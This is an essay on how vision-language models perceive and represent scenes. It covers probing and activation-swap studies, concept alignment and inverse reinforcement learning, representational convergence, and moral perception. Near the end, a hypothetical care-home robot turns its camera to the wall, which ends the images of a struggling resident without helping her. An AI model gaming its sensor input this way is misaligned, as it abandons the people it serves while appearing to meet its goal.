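H(side) is the uncertainty about which side the square is on before anyone looks at the activations. It is 1 bit if the square appears equally often on each side. In that case, if the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the side.

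This is a low bar, because the raw pixels also carry the full bit. A powerful enough classifier could find the shapes in them before the model has processed anything. A network's activations preserve most of its input, so a powerful probe can extract almost anything from them by doing the processing itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, usually linear ones, which only add up weighted activations. Harding justifies this by treating a probe as a stand-in for the way the model's later layers might read the information. Another safeguard is to train the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it can learn those too, it can memorise, and its success with the real labels means little.

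A probe can also succeed by detecting the wrong thing. If the square was red whenever it was on the left and blue whenever it was on the right, a probe for its position might only be detecting its colour.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* by varying the colours, shapes and objects in their pictures. Each picture had three items in a row or column. They trained linear probes on the objects' visual tokens from 90 pictures, taken just before those tokens enter the language model. On 30 new pictures, the probes identified each object's place almost perfectly.

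The researchers then applied the same probes to the blank background. Tokens above and below an object also indicated its place in the row, so the probe's predictions formed strips across the picture. Some of this may be trivial, because a token in the left third of a picture could encode its own location rather than a relation between two things, such as "left of the circle". To separate absolute position from relative position, the researchers shifted whole rows sideways, so that the last item in one row occupied the same spot as the first item in another. They concluded that the encoder represents both.

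Probes find only the properties that a researcher has thought to look for. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead label visual tokens with words, using a method that needs no training. They ran nearly three million captions through a language model and stored activations for the words at several layers. To label a visual token, they find the stored activations that point in the most similar direction and return the words those came from. For one patch of a tall building, the closest match was "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

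An older method, the logit lens, converts an activation into the word the model would output from it. It works best in the last layers and tends to give the next word instead of the current one. For example, when a picture contained the printed word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato".

Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words fitted the patch. Averaged over 15 models, GPT-5 accepted LatentLens's labels for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The figure was lower for some widely used models, including 33% to 35% for the two larger ones from the LLaVA and Qwen families. The standard is also generous, because only one of the five words has to fit, and that word may describe something elsewhere in the picture or be only loosely related to the patch. LatentLens also always returns the nearest words available,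 even if a token tracks something that no caption mentions.

For the square and the circle, such labels would leave out which side the square is on, since they might read "square" at one patch and "circle" at another in either arrangement. The background strips that help to carry the order would presumably get a label like "white". Krojer and colleagues say that they did not study whether the content they label affects the model's behaviour, so the labels bear on Harding's first criterion but not the second.

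### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses the information, Harding proposes erasing it and seeing whether the answers get worse. Suppose the probe gives a 98% probability that the square is on the left, and the model's answer is "red". The researcher alters the activations until the probe gives 50% for each side. If the model was using this information, its answer should now vary between "red" and "blue". If the answer is "purple" instead, the alteration has probably damaged something else, and the worse answer isn't evidence that the model used the information. The researcher should also train probes for other properties, such as the shapes' colours, and check that their readings haven't changed.

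Existing methods only approximate this. One method trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still recover the property afterwards, in which case the model's later layers might too. The method can also remove too much, because the directions that carry the square's position may also carry part of its colour.

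Cui and colleagues swapped visual tokens between pictures instead. For example, a second picture has the same shapes in reverse order, with the red square on the right. The researchers replaced the tokens from the left strip of the first picture, which shows the red square, with those from the right strip of the second, which also shows the red square. They did the same for the blue triangle. Each position still contained the same shape, but the tokens there came from a picture in which that shape was on the other side. When asked about the shape to the left of the circle, the model now said "blue" instead of "red".

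Swapping only the tokens for the shapes, and not those for the background, had no reliable effect. The model was evidently using the information about order that the probes had found in the background. The result held for most of the five open models tested, although in one, Pixtral-12B, the language model seemed to compute the order itself.

The researchers also copied the activations at the last word of the question from one picture's run into another's. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying them at layers 20 to 22 made the model choose the item whose position in its row matched that of the correct item in the other picture. Copying them at layer 23 or later made the model give the colour from the other picture. The state seems to represent something like "the third one" at first and something like "black" later. This kind of evidence helps with the disjunction problem because it can distinguish between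 two contents that would fit the same record of when a state is active.

In a further test, Cui and colleagues erased the order by replacing each shape's tokens with tokens from a picture of that shape alone in the middle, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Accuracy on the shapes fell from 100% to 62% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 99% to 64% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It stayed well above the 33% expected from guessing because the language model rebuilt the order in its middle layers, probably from the sequence in which the tokens arrived. If a back-up like this worked perfectly, erasing the signal would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had never used the signal.

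There is evidence of similar back-ups for recognising parts of objects. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used the logit lens to see how high the word "ear" ranked at the patches showing a cat's ear, in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. A patch of ear may look like any other fur, so the model needs the rest of the cat to identify it. The researchers therefore stopped the ear's patches from drawing on the rest of the picture:

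| Where they blocked the context | Effect on identifying the part |
|---|---|
| Language model only | Slight loss |
| Vision encoder only | Moderate loss, because the language model recovered much of it |
| Both | Large loss |

Normally the language model uses a result that the encoder has computed, but it can do much of that work itself if the encoder hasn't. This makes it harder to say that perception ends at the encoder. The language model could do this here only because other patches still carried information about the cat. It couldn't have recovered a detail that no patch preserved, such as a hairline fracture lost when software shrank an X-ray.

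### Visual reasoning that makes no difference

Some recent models produce extra tokens, typically 6 to 12, before they answer. Each token is a list of numbers instead of a word, and developers intend the tokens to work somewhat like mental images. During training, the model gets a helpful picture, usually a crop of the region that contains the answer, and learns to produce tokens like those the encoder would give for that picture.

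In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues replaced these tokens in four models with zeros, random noise or tokens from part of an unrelated picture, or skipped them. On two benchmarks, every model stayed within 2 percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one replacement. On a third, VisCoT, tokens from an unrelated picture changed accuracy by at most 2 points, and tokens from the correct crop raised it by at most 4.

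The unrelated pictures are the most informative of these replacements because they should have misled a model that relied on the tokens. Zeros lowered the score of one version of a model called Monet from 76% to 41%, but the same version scored 78% when the tokens were skipped. The zeros therefore probably disrupted the model because it had never been given such input, as with the answer "purple" in the erasing test.

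The models probably ignore these tokens because a crop adds nothing to a picture they already have. Viveiros and colleagues tested this by retraining one of the models, LanteRn, on pictures with the relevant region masked, so that only the extra tokens contained it. The retrained model scored 75% with the correct tokens and 61% with tokens from an unrelated picture, so it had learned to use them.

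In another test, the model had to work out how Tetris-like shapes would look after a rotation. It scored 86% when the researchers supplied the correct tokens, but only 33% with the tokens it produced itself. Guessing would get 25%. The model was using the tokens, but its own carried too little information, since the tokens such models produce are nearly the same from one problem to the next. It therefore met Harding's second criterion, which the original models failed, but mostly failed the first. Someone who saw only the answers and the description "visual reasoning" couldn't have told these failures apart.

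### Encoded but not reported

A model can also encode a fact about a picture but fail to use it in its answer. With the five-legged animals, a probe on the encoder's output could tell the leg counts apart, but the models still gave the usual number. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (September 2026) argues that such gaps between what a model encodes and what it answers are common.

Its measure starts with a question about a picture, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Software finds the region that the question is about and blurs it. The paper then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, by adding up the following quantity over the possible tokens:

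P(token | clear picture) × ln[P(token | clear picture) / P(token | blurred picture)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the clear picture and 80% with the blurred one, and "no" the rest, the total is:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

The paper treats anything below 0.05 as insensitive. If "yes" had dropped to 50%, the total would have been about 0.37. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the questions fell below 0.05. The models still made some use of the pictures. When the researchers blurred the whole image, only 6% of the questions tested on Qwen3-VL-8B fell below the threshold.

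For the main experiment, the researchers kept the 83 of 200 questions to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. They trained a probe on each of the six models' encoders to distinguish the clear pictures from the blurred ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models' most likely answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the 83 questions. The paper concludes that the encoders register the change but the language models don't reflect it in their answers.

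The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the 83 questions because one of the six models barely reacted to them, which explains why that model changed only two of its answers. The other five models each changed between five and nine. The selection probably lowered their figures too, since questions that have little effect on one model tend to have little effect on the others. The paper also calculates the gap by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that only guessed would still produce a gap of 0.4 to 0.5.

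A more serious problem is that the probes detect blur, while the questions are about things such as spoons. A model that still answers "yes" when the spoon is blurred may be showing constancy, since the spoon is still there. In other cases there may have been nothing relevant to blur. POPE supplied 100 of the 200 questions, and about half of the questions in POPE are about objects that aren't in the picture. Yet the software found a region for more than 97% of its POPE questions, so it must often have marked something else, and blurring that shouldn't change the answer.

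The five-legged animals are better evidence of a gap, because the probe detected the same property the question was about. One could run a similar test by editing the spoon out of the picture. If a probe for spoons then showed that it was missing and the model still answered "yes", the model would have encoded the spoon's absence without reporting it.

Researchers can also narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by asking the model further questions. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, gave four open models questions that require both recognising something and knowing a fact about it. They counted a thing as recognised if the model said yes to its correct name and no to three wrong ones. When a model recognised the thing but answered the question wrongly, they asked again and included the name. One model, for example, recognised a pale tussock moth,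 which is native to Europe and Asia, but said that it came from the East Coast of North America. The table gives the range over the four models:

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even when given the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only when given the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |

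The remaining answers were correct. On these figures, most mistakes came from not knowing the fact. The last row looks like a failure to connect what the model saw with what it knew. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that recognition can happen too late in the language model for the model to look up the fact. But the recognition test may be too easy. The wrong names were chosen at random from the same broad group, such as other mammals for a mammal, so a model might pass with only a rough idea of what it was looking at. Telling it the name would then give it information it hadn't got from the image.

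The researchers also trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model began to answer. Probes on the visual tokens best predicted whether the model would recognise the thing, and probes on the last few tokens of the prompt best predicted whether its answer would be right. No probe reliably separated facts the model lacked from facts it had but couldn't retrieve. The best averaged 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random scores. Another probe almost perfectly separated things a model had never recognised from things it stopped recognising after the researchers degraded the picture, but as with the blurred spoons, it may have been detecting the damage.

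### When the state itself is wrong

Suppose the square is on the left but the model wrongly outputs "blue". Its activations might indicate that the square is on the right, or they might be correct and later layers might misuse them. They might also carry no information about the side, in which case the model doesn't represent the square's position and so can't misrepresent it. Harding suggests changing the activations towards indicating the correct side while leaving everything else alone. If the answer improves as expected, the original state was a misrepresentation.

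Taken literally, this test counts some weak representations as misrepresentations. If the probe already gave "left" 70%, raising that to 95% might also correct the answer, even though the state already favoured the correct side. A stricter version would also require the probe to favour the wrong side before the correction.

This distinction affects how we should interpret the attempt by Cui and colleagues to correct mistakes about natural photographs. They asked two small models whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They then added the directions that their position probes had learned to every visual token. Accuracy rose from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma 3. But for these figures, the researchers used whatever strength worked best for each photograph. They also ran a fairer test, in which they chose one strength using some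 of the failures and applied it to others:

| Model | Relation | Failures corrected | Corrected by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Left or right | 10 of 31 | 5 of 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Above or below | 8 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Gemma 3 | Left or right | 9 of 41 | 7 of 41 |
| Gemma 3 | Above or below | 6 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

In total, the method corrected 33 of 114 failures, while random directions corrected 16, so the effect is probably real but modest. The method adds the same directions to every token, wherever the objects are, so it can't give the model information about which side an object is on. It presumably makes information already there easier to use. This suggests that, for the photographs whose answers it corrected, the state was weak rather than wrong.

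The token swap comes closer to showing misrepresentation. After the swap, the activations put the square in the wrong place although the picture is unchanged, and the model gives the answer that would be right if the activations were accurate. This shows that a wrong internal state can mislead the model, but the researchers created that state by altering a correct one. They also used only pictures that the model had answered correctly. This makes it reasonable to assume that the borrowed activations were accurate, but it leaves out the mistakes that models make by themselves.

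### Counting characters in text

Perception is easier to check in a task that involves only text, because researchers can calculate the correct value of some properties exactly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, since superseded, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to know how long each token is. It also has to keep a running total, compare that total with the line width and account for the length of the next word. For example, if earlier lines were 60 characters long and the current one has reached 53, only 7 remain and "perceive" won't fit.

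The researchers found that the activations for the running total lie along a curve in a few dimensions, with similar totals close together. Some attention heads in effect rotate this curve so it lines up with the one for the line width when the end of the line is near. Changing the activations that carry the total changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model was using them.

They also found something like an illusion. Certain character sequences, such as a pair of at signs, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the at signs, which mark positions in some files that list code changes. This made the model's estimate of its place in the line wrong. The researchers could trace the cause, and they hadn't edited any activations to produce the error.

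This case seems to meet all three of Harding's criteria, more clearly than any of the image studies do. It is less clear that this is perception. The model computes a property that no single token specifies, much as a visual system computes size from an image, but the property belongs to the text itself, not to anything in the surroundings.

### Which criteria present methods can establish

With images, researchers can fairly routinely show that the content is there, as long as they probe for the property in question and not for something correlated with it, such as blur. For simple properties in artificial pictures, they can also show that the system uses the content. The best tests need two pictures that differ in exactly one fact, and Cui and colleagues say that unmodified photographs can't currently provide such pairs. For example, moving a real cup to the other side of a plate also changes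 its shadow and what it hides.

Researchers can only partly check the third criterion. They can put a model into a wrong state and observe the corresponding wrong answer, which shows that misrepresentation is possible. But they can't yet reliably show that an ordinary mistake about a photograph came from a wrong state, rather than from a weak one or a correct one that the model failed to use. All of these experiments require access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders for their leading models.

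A state that met all three criteria could still be about any of several things. In Harding's account, the researcher chooses the task, and the account leaves aside whether a model's states are about the world independently of human interpretation. If the task is to report which shape is on the left, the experiments can show that a state represents "left" for that task. They can't show whether the state is about a square in front of a camera or a red region in an image file, because the answer depends on which theory of content one accepts.

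## Sharing human values: does an AI need to see a scene as people do?

A woman crossing a park comes to a flower bed between her and the gate. She could walk over it in 5 steps, but she walks round it in 8. A robot watching her might correctly identify the woman, the gate and every step, yet misunderstand her choice because it has no category for flower beds and treats everything green as grass.

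Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that mistakes like this are a general danger. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. The woman wants to spare the flowers, and an observer without the concept of a flower bed can't attribute that wish to her. An AI has value alignment if its goals fit what people value, and concept alignment if it divides a scene into the same categories as people do. Rane and colleagues claim that value alignment requires concept alignment.

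### Working out what the walker wants

Suppose that each step costs the woman 1 and trampling flowers costs her 6. Going round then costs 8 in total, and going across costs 5 + 6 = 11. People don't always choose the cheapest option, so researchers often use a softmax rule, which makes an option more likely the less it costs:

P(round) = e^(−8) / (e^(−8) + e^(−11)) = 0.95

The robot sees only grass, so it thinks that going across costs 5:

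P(round) = e^(−8) / (e^(−8) + e^(−5)) = 0.05

The robot has just watched her do something it gave a 5% chance, so it looks for another explanation. Perhaps she likes walking, and each step is worth 1 to her instead of -1. She would then have a 95% chance of going round. If the robot considered the two explanations equally likely at the start, it is now 95% confident that she likes walking. As her guide, it would take her the long way everywhere and over any flower beds on the route.

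Inferring goals from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The observer watches a series of actions, ζ, and infers the rewards, R, that the person was pursuing:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer needs to know what the person thought each action would lead to. The standard method assumes that the person understood this correctly. Rane and colleagues point out that people plan with simplified pictures of their surroundings, which leave out whatever they haven't noticed or don't know about. They call such a picture a construal, and write it T̃. The observer should infer it together with the rewards:

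P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

For example, if someone is standing in a bike lane, an observer who assumes they know it's a bike lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. Similarly, if a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, an assistant that treats everything the surgeon does as intentional won't mention it.

Suppose a man in the park also cares about flowers, but walks straight across a bed of seedlings because he hasn't noticed them. An observer who assumes that everyone notices the seedlings gives this choice a probability of 0.05 if he cares about flowers and 0.95 if he doesn't, so it becomes 95% confident that he doesn't care. An observer who thinks that half of all walkers overlook seedlings gives the choice a probability of (0.05 + 0.95)/2 = 0.5 if he cares, so it is only 66% confident that he doesn't. The man then walks round a bed in full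 bloom, which nobody could miss. The two walks cancel out for the first observer, which is now 50% confident that he cares about flowers, while the second is 91% confident.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, |R|max is the largest possible reward, and the last term measures how much the person's picture of how things work, T̃, differs from how they really work, T. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as distant consequences matter more. This is an upper bound, and the typical loss could be much smaller.

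### The experiment with people

To test the idea, Rane and colleagues used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles were blocks of nine squares, and some blocks had lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Four simulated walkers each went through three mazes. The walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they realised they could use the notches.

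The hardest walker to interpret preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches. It could reach the pink goal in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only rewards concluded with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while one that inferred rewards and construals together correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

The researchers then asked 100 people to judge the same walkers. Between 98% and 99% were right about each of the three easier walkers' preferences, and 70% were right about the hardest. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the other program's.

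Each correlation rests on only four walkers, so the difference between the correlations is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for someone else's construal when they know what that person might have missed, but not that they would do so without a hint. The joint program was given similar help, because it only had to choose between two construals that the researchers had written for it. Rane and colleagues accept that such a simple list would be inadequate in the real world.

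The observer of the maze knows about notches and has to work out whether the walker does, whereas the robot in the park itself lacks a concept. Joint inference can't help the robot, because the robot can only choose among explanations it can represent.

### Matching or translating

But the robot may not need the woman's concept. Suppose it learns to assign a penalty of 6 to her stepping on any patch of ground that has several colours and plants taller than 10 centimetres. If all the flower beds in the park fit that description and nothing else does, the robot will predict her route as well as someone who knows what flowers are. Its translation of her concept works in this park in summer but fails in winter, when the beds are bare soil.

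Whether a translation exists depends on how the two sets of categories overlap. If the robot distinguishes 40 kinds of plant and the woman distinguishes only flowers from grass, her "flowers" might combine 25 of its kinds. The robot's categories are finer than hers, but nothing she cares about gets lost. If the robot instead sorts ground by how wet it is, parts of both the lawn and the flower bed will count as damp. No combination of its categories then picks out the flowers, however many degrees of wetness it can distinguish.

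Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, worry about this second kind of case. They compare it to a discussion of motion between a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton, who use the same word but divide up the subject so differently that neither can assess the other's claims. They also describe a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and the child might struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice.

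The juice example seems to me to support translation more than matching. The adult doesn't share the child's concept of "more", but can predict which glass the child will complain about, and can avoid the argument by using two identical glasses. An AI with better concepts than ours might serve us well in the same way. For example, a gardening robot that could tell flower seedlings from weeds would protect flowers that the woman would have stepped on.

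But the child can't check whether the adult is being fair, and people might be in the same position with an AI whose concepts they couldn't follow. Finer concepts can also raise questions that a person's values don't yet cover. The robot might ask whether dandelions count as flowers, which the woman may never have thought about. Rane and colleagues welcome unfamiliar ways of thinking where the aim is discovery, as when the program AlphaGo won a game of Go with a move no human would have made. But they don't want self-driving cars to make mistakes no human driver would make.

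Rane and colleagues also draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behaviour would fit either. They conclude that fluent language isn't enough to show that an AI shares our concepts. But people can have the same doubt about each other's concepts and still cooperate, so value alignment requires removing only the doubts that would affect what the AI does.

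Concept alignment needn't come first in time either. If ten people in a row walk round the same patch, a robot that sees only grass should give that a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A liking for walking can't explain the detours if the same people cut across the lawn elsewhere. The robot then has a reason to look for something different about the patch, and people's unexplained preference for avoiding it might lead the robot to learn to recognise flower beds.

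### Do models come to share our categories?

If capable systems all divided the world in the same way, concept alignment might not need any special effort. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this, that neural networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then found each item's nearest neighbours, the items that the model represented most similarly. If a picture of a harbour and its caption have 3 of their 10 nearest neighbours in common, the score is 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different senses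 may capture different information. Touch, for example, can convey shape but not colour.

Two later studies weakened the case for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is nothing in common to measure. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and checking how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

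Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that vision and language models agree only coarsely even about neighbours. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their 10 nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image-text pairs, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. Two vision models or two language models still shared 35% to 62% of theirs in collections of a million or more. For a photograph of a car, a large collection lets the vision model find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both choices are reasonable. When the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, agreement held steady, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

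*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this dispute to different standards of agreement. The original evidence was about shared neighbours, and sharing some neighbours is a much weaker condition than having the same representation.

In October 2026, Gideoni and colleagues argued that larger models won't close the gap, because the differences come from the data. A caption that calls a picture "green" doesn't specify the shade, so a model can't learn the shade from the caption, however long it trains. Relations between concepts differ too. In language models, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". When the researchers tested thousands of such analogies, every text model had the right answer among its first ten at least 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for every vision model.

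They also trained a version of LLaVA whose encoder had learned only from labelled images, and removed a few everyday concepts from the pictures and text used to connect the encoder to the language model. The encoder and the language model had each already learned these concepts, yet the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when nothing was removed. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, and misidentified an umbrella as a kite.

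The pizza description is a fair translation that someone who wanted lunch could use, but calling an umbrella a kite is wrong. Commercial models presumably train on plenty of labelled pictures of both, so the result matters more for things that people rarely photograph and name together. The prediction about scale is also an inference from existing models. Even if it is right and images and text never fully converge, they could still agree enough for most purposes.

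In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosophers Landau and Keren (2026) argue that even full convergence would leave the disjunction problem unsolved. Like Shea, they suggest looking at what each system does with its states. That also seems the right approach to values, because we can see the woman's concern for flowers in where she will and won't step.

Agreement between models doesn't establish agreement with people, either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people on tasks such as naming silhouettes, which networks did poorly on in the shape study by Kato, He and colleagues. This time 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. But only four, led by Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded), overlapped with people in which pictures they got wrong as much as people overlap with each other. Models that resembled people on one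 task often didn't on another, so a single score for human-like perception would be misleading.

### Training on human similarity judgements

Developers can also teach a model to group things as people do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started from 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They adjusted one large vision model to imitate these judgments, used it to label 10 million new sets of three photographs, and trained other models on the labels.

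They then tested the models on new human judgements at three levels. Guessing would match people's majority answer a third of the time:

| What the choice depended on | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences, such as animals and tools | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
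| The boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models can score higher than people because the test compares them with the majority answer, which individuals often depart from. The biggest gains were in broad categories. Before training, one classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. After training, it represented them as closer to other animals. This matters for values because a system that groups lizards with fruit may not apply a rule against hurting animals to lizards.

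The training that made these models more like people also generally helped them with ordinary tasks. It improved 32 of 40 results when models had to learn a new category from a single example, and it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool vision models.

Even so, people have no single way of grouping things for a model to copy. DT Next's *Vision gap*, an article by researchers in visual perception, gives the example of a coffee mug. In a cupboard it belongs with other things to drink from, but its size matters most to someone packing a box. Given a mug, a wine glass and a glass ornament, a person laying the table would pick the ornament as the odd one out, while a person wrapping fragile things would pick the mug. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's work from the 1970s, which found that people's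 judgements of similarity depend on context.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context, and that people from different cultures may group things differently. They add that human judgement has flaws that a technical system perhaps shouldn't copy. Most of the objects in such tests, like mugs and lizards, have little moral significance, so a model could agree with people about all of them and still be unable to tell a friendly shove from an assault.

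### Noticing that someone needs help

Some philosophers think people can see moral features of a situation, much as they see that a plate is round. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a woman who finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish but always treats her politely. The woman suspects she has been snobbish and jealous, so she tries to look at her daughter-in-law fairly. In time she comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and youthful, though neither woman's outward behaviour has changed. Murdoch thinks much of moral life consists in this kind of attention, and that what people see has often settled what they will do by the time they have to choose.

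Lawrence Blum gives a more everyday example in his work on moral perception from the 1990s. John and Joan are sitting on an underground train while a woman stands nearby with heavy shopping bags. Both can see her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John doesn't help because it never occurs to him that there is anything to do. He isn't callous, and he might offer her his seat at once if someone pointed out her discomfort.

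Robert Audi makes the most literal claim. In *Moral Perception* (2013), he argues that someone who sees one person beat another can see that a wrong is being done, by seeing the features that make the beating wrong. He doesn't think wrongness has a look of its own, the way red does.

One objection is that people judge an act to be cruel rather than see that it is. A vet straightening a dog's broken leg in an emergency and a man twisting it for fun might look the same for several seconds. Their purposes make one act kind and the other cruel, and an onlooker has to work those purposes out. On this view, people see the grip and hear the yelp, then infer cruelty so quickly that they don't notice the inference.

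Audi's defenders can answer that ordinary perception also goes beyond the stimulus, as when a square table looks square from an angle. But the visual system can work out the table's shape from the light and the viewer's movements, while nothing in the light distinguishes the vet's purpose from the torturer's. So the objection seems right about cruelty, at least in cases like this one. It is weaker for needs like the standing passenger's, because discomfort often shows in a person's face and posture.

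For an AI, it matters more whether it notices the need than whether we call the noticing perception or judgement. Suppose a robot in a care home is bringing someone tea when it passes a resident who can't get her arm into her coat. If a user describes her difficulty and asks what to do, the model that controls the robot gives a kind and sensible answer 98% of the time. Without a description, it notices such things 30% of the time. Its chance of helping is

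P(helps) = P(notices) × P(responds well | notices) = 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.29.

Perfecting its reasoning would raise this only to 0.30, while noticing twice as often would raise it to 0.59. A written ethics test would measure only the 98%, because its questions already describe the need. The model could show excellent values on that test and still fail to notice most of the people it was supposed to help.

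An experimenter could measure the other factor by asking a model what is happening in a photograph and, separately, whether anyone in it needs help. A model that mentions the resident's difficulty only in reply to the second question can recognise the need but doesn't bring it up unless asked. Similarly, Rosenberg and colleagues found that rewording their questions brought models' answers about feelings closer to people's. The test would also need photographs in which nobody needs help, since a model could otherwise do well by always answering yes.

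If a model recognises needs only when asked, its developers could have it regularly ask itself whether anyone nearby needs help. That might be enough for the resident with the coat. It would work less well if two members of staff were discussing her as though she weren't there, because she might not need help with anything. Developers could add a question about humiliation, but they would have to think of it in advance. Murdoch's kind of attention is useful when nobody has thought of the right question.

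## Systems that act on their own inputs: prediction, sensors and values

When a system can act, its actions partly determine what it perceives, so it matters whether its goals concern the world or its input. A care-home robot that sees a resident struggling with her coat can help her into it or turn its camera to the wall. Either action ends the images of someone in difficulty, so a robot that aims only to end those images has no reason to prefer helping. A classifier that only labels the photographs people send it can't change its input in either way.

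### Changing a belief or changing the world

Active inference extends predictive processing from perception to action. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the AI researcher Kulveit describes someone who predicts they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Their hand is empty, so the prediction doesn't match what they sense. They can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup.

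Most predictions give way to evidence. The theory treats the ones that don't as goals. Kulveit's example is body temperature, for which evolution seems to have fixed the prediction. In the formula for the parked car, a fixed prediction is a prior with a tiny variance. If the prior is 37 degrees with a variance of 0.01, and the body's sensors report 35 degrees with a variance of 1, then:

K = 0.01/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.01

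estimate = 37 + 0.01 × (35 − 37) = 36.98

The cold hardly changes the estimate, so an error of about 2 degrees remains until the person gets warmer. People also learn that they usually wear a sweater in cold weather, and this learned prediction makes them pick one up on the way out.

Read literally, the sum also means that a freezing person believes they are warm. Kulveit accepts the milder implication that people are prone to wishful thinking, so someone who hopes to meet a friend may mistake a stranger for them. A critic could object that a prediction no evidence can change is really an intention, because we should change a belief that doesn't fit the world, whereas we try to change the world to fit a desire. Kulveit replies that beliefs and desires differ mainly at the edge of the body, where muscles can reduce a mismatch but light receptors can only detect it.

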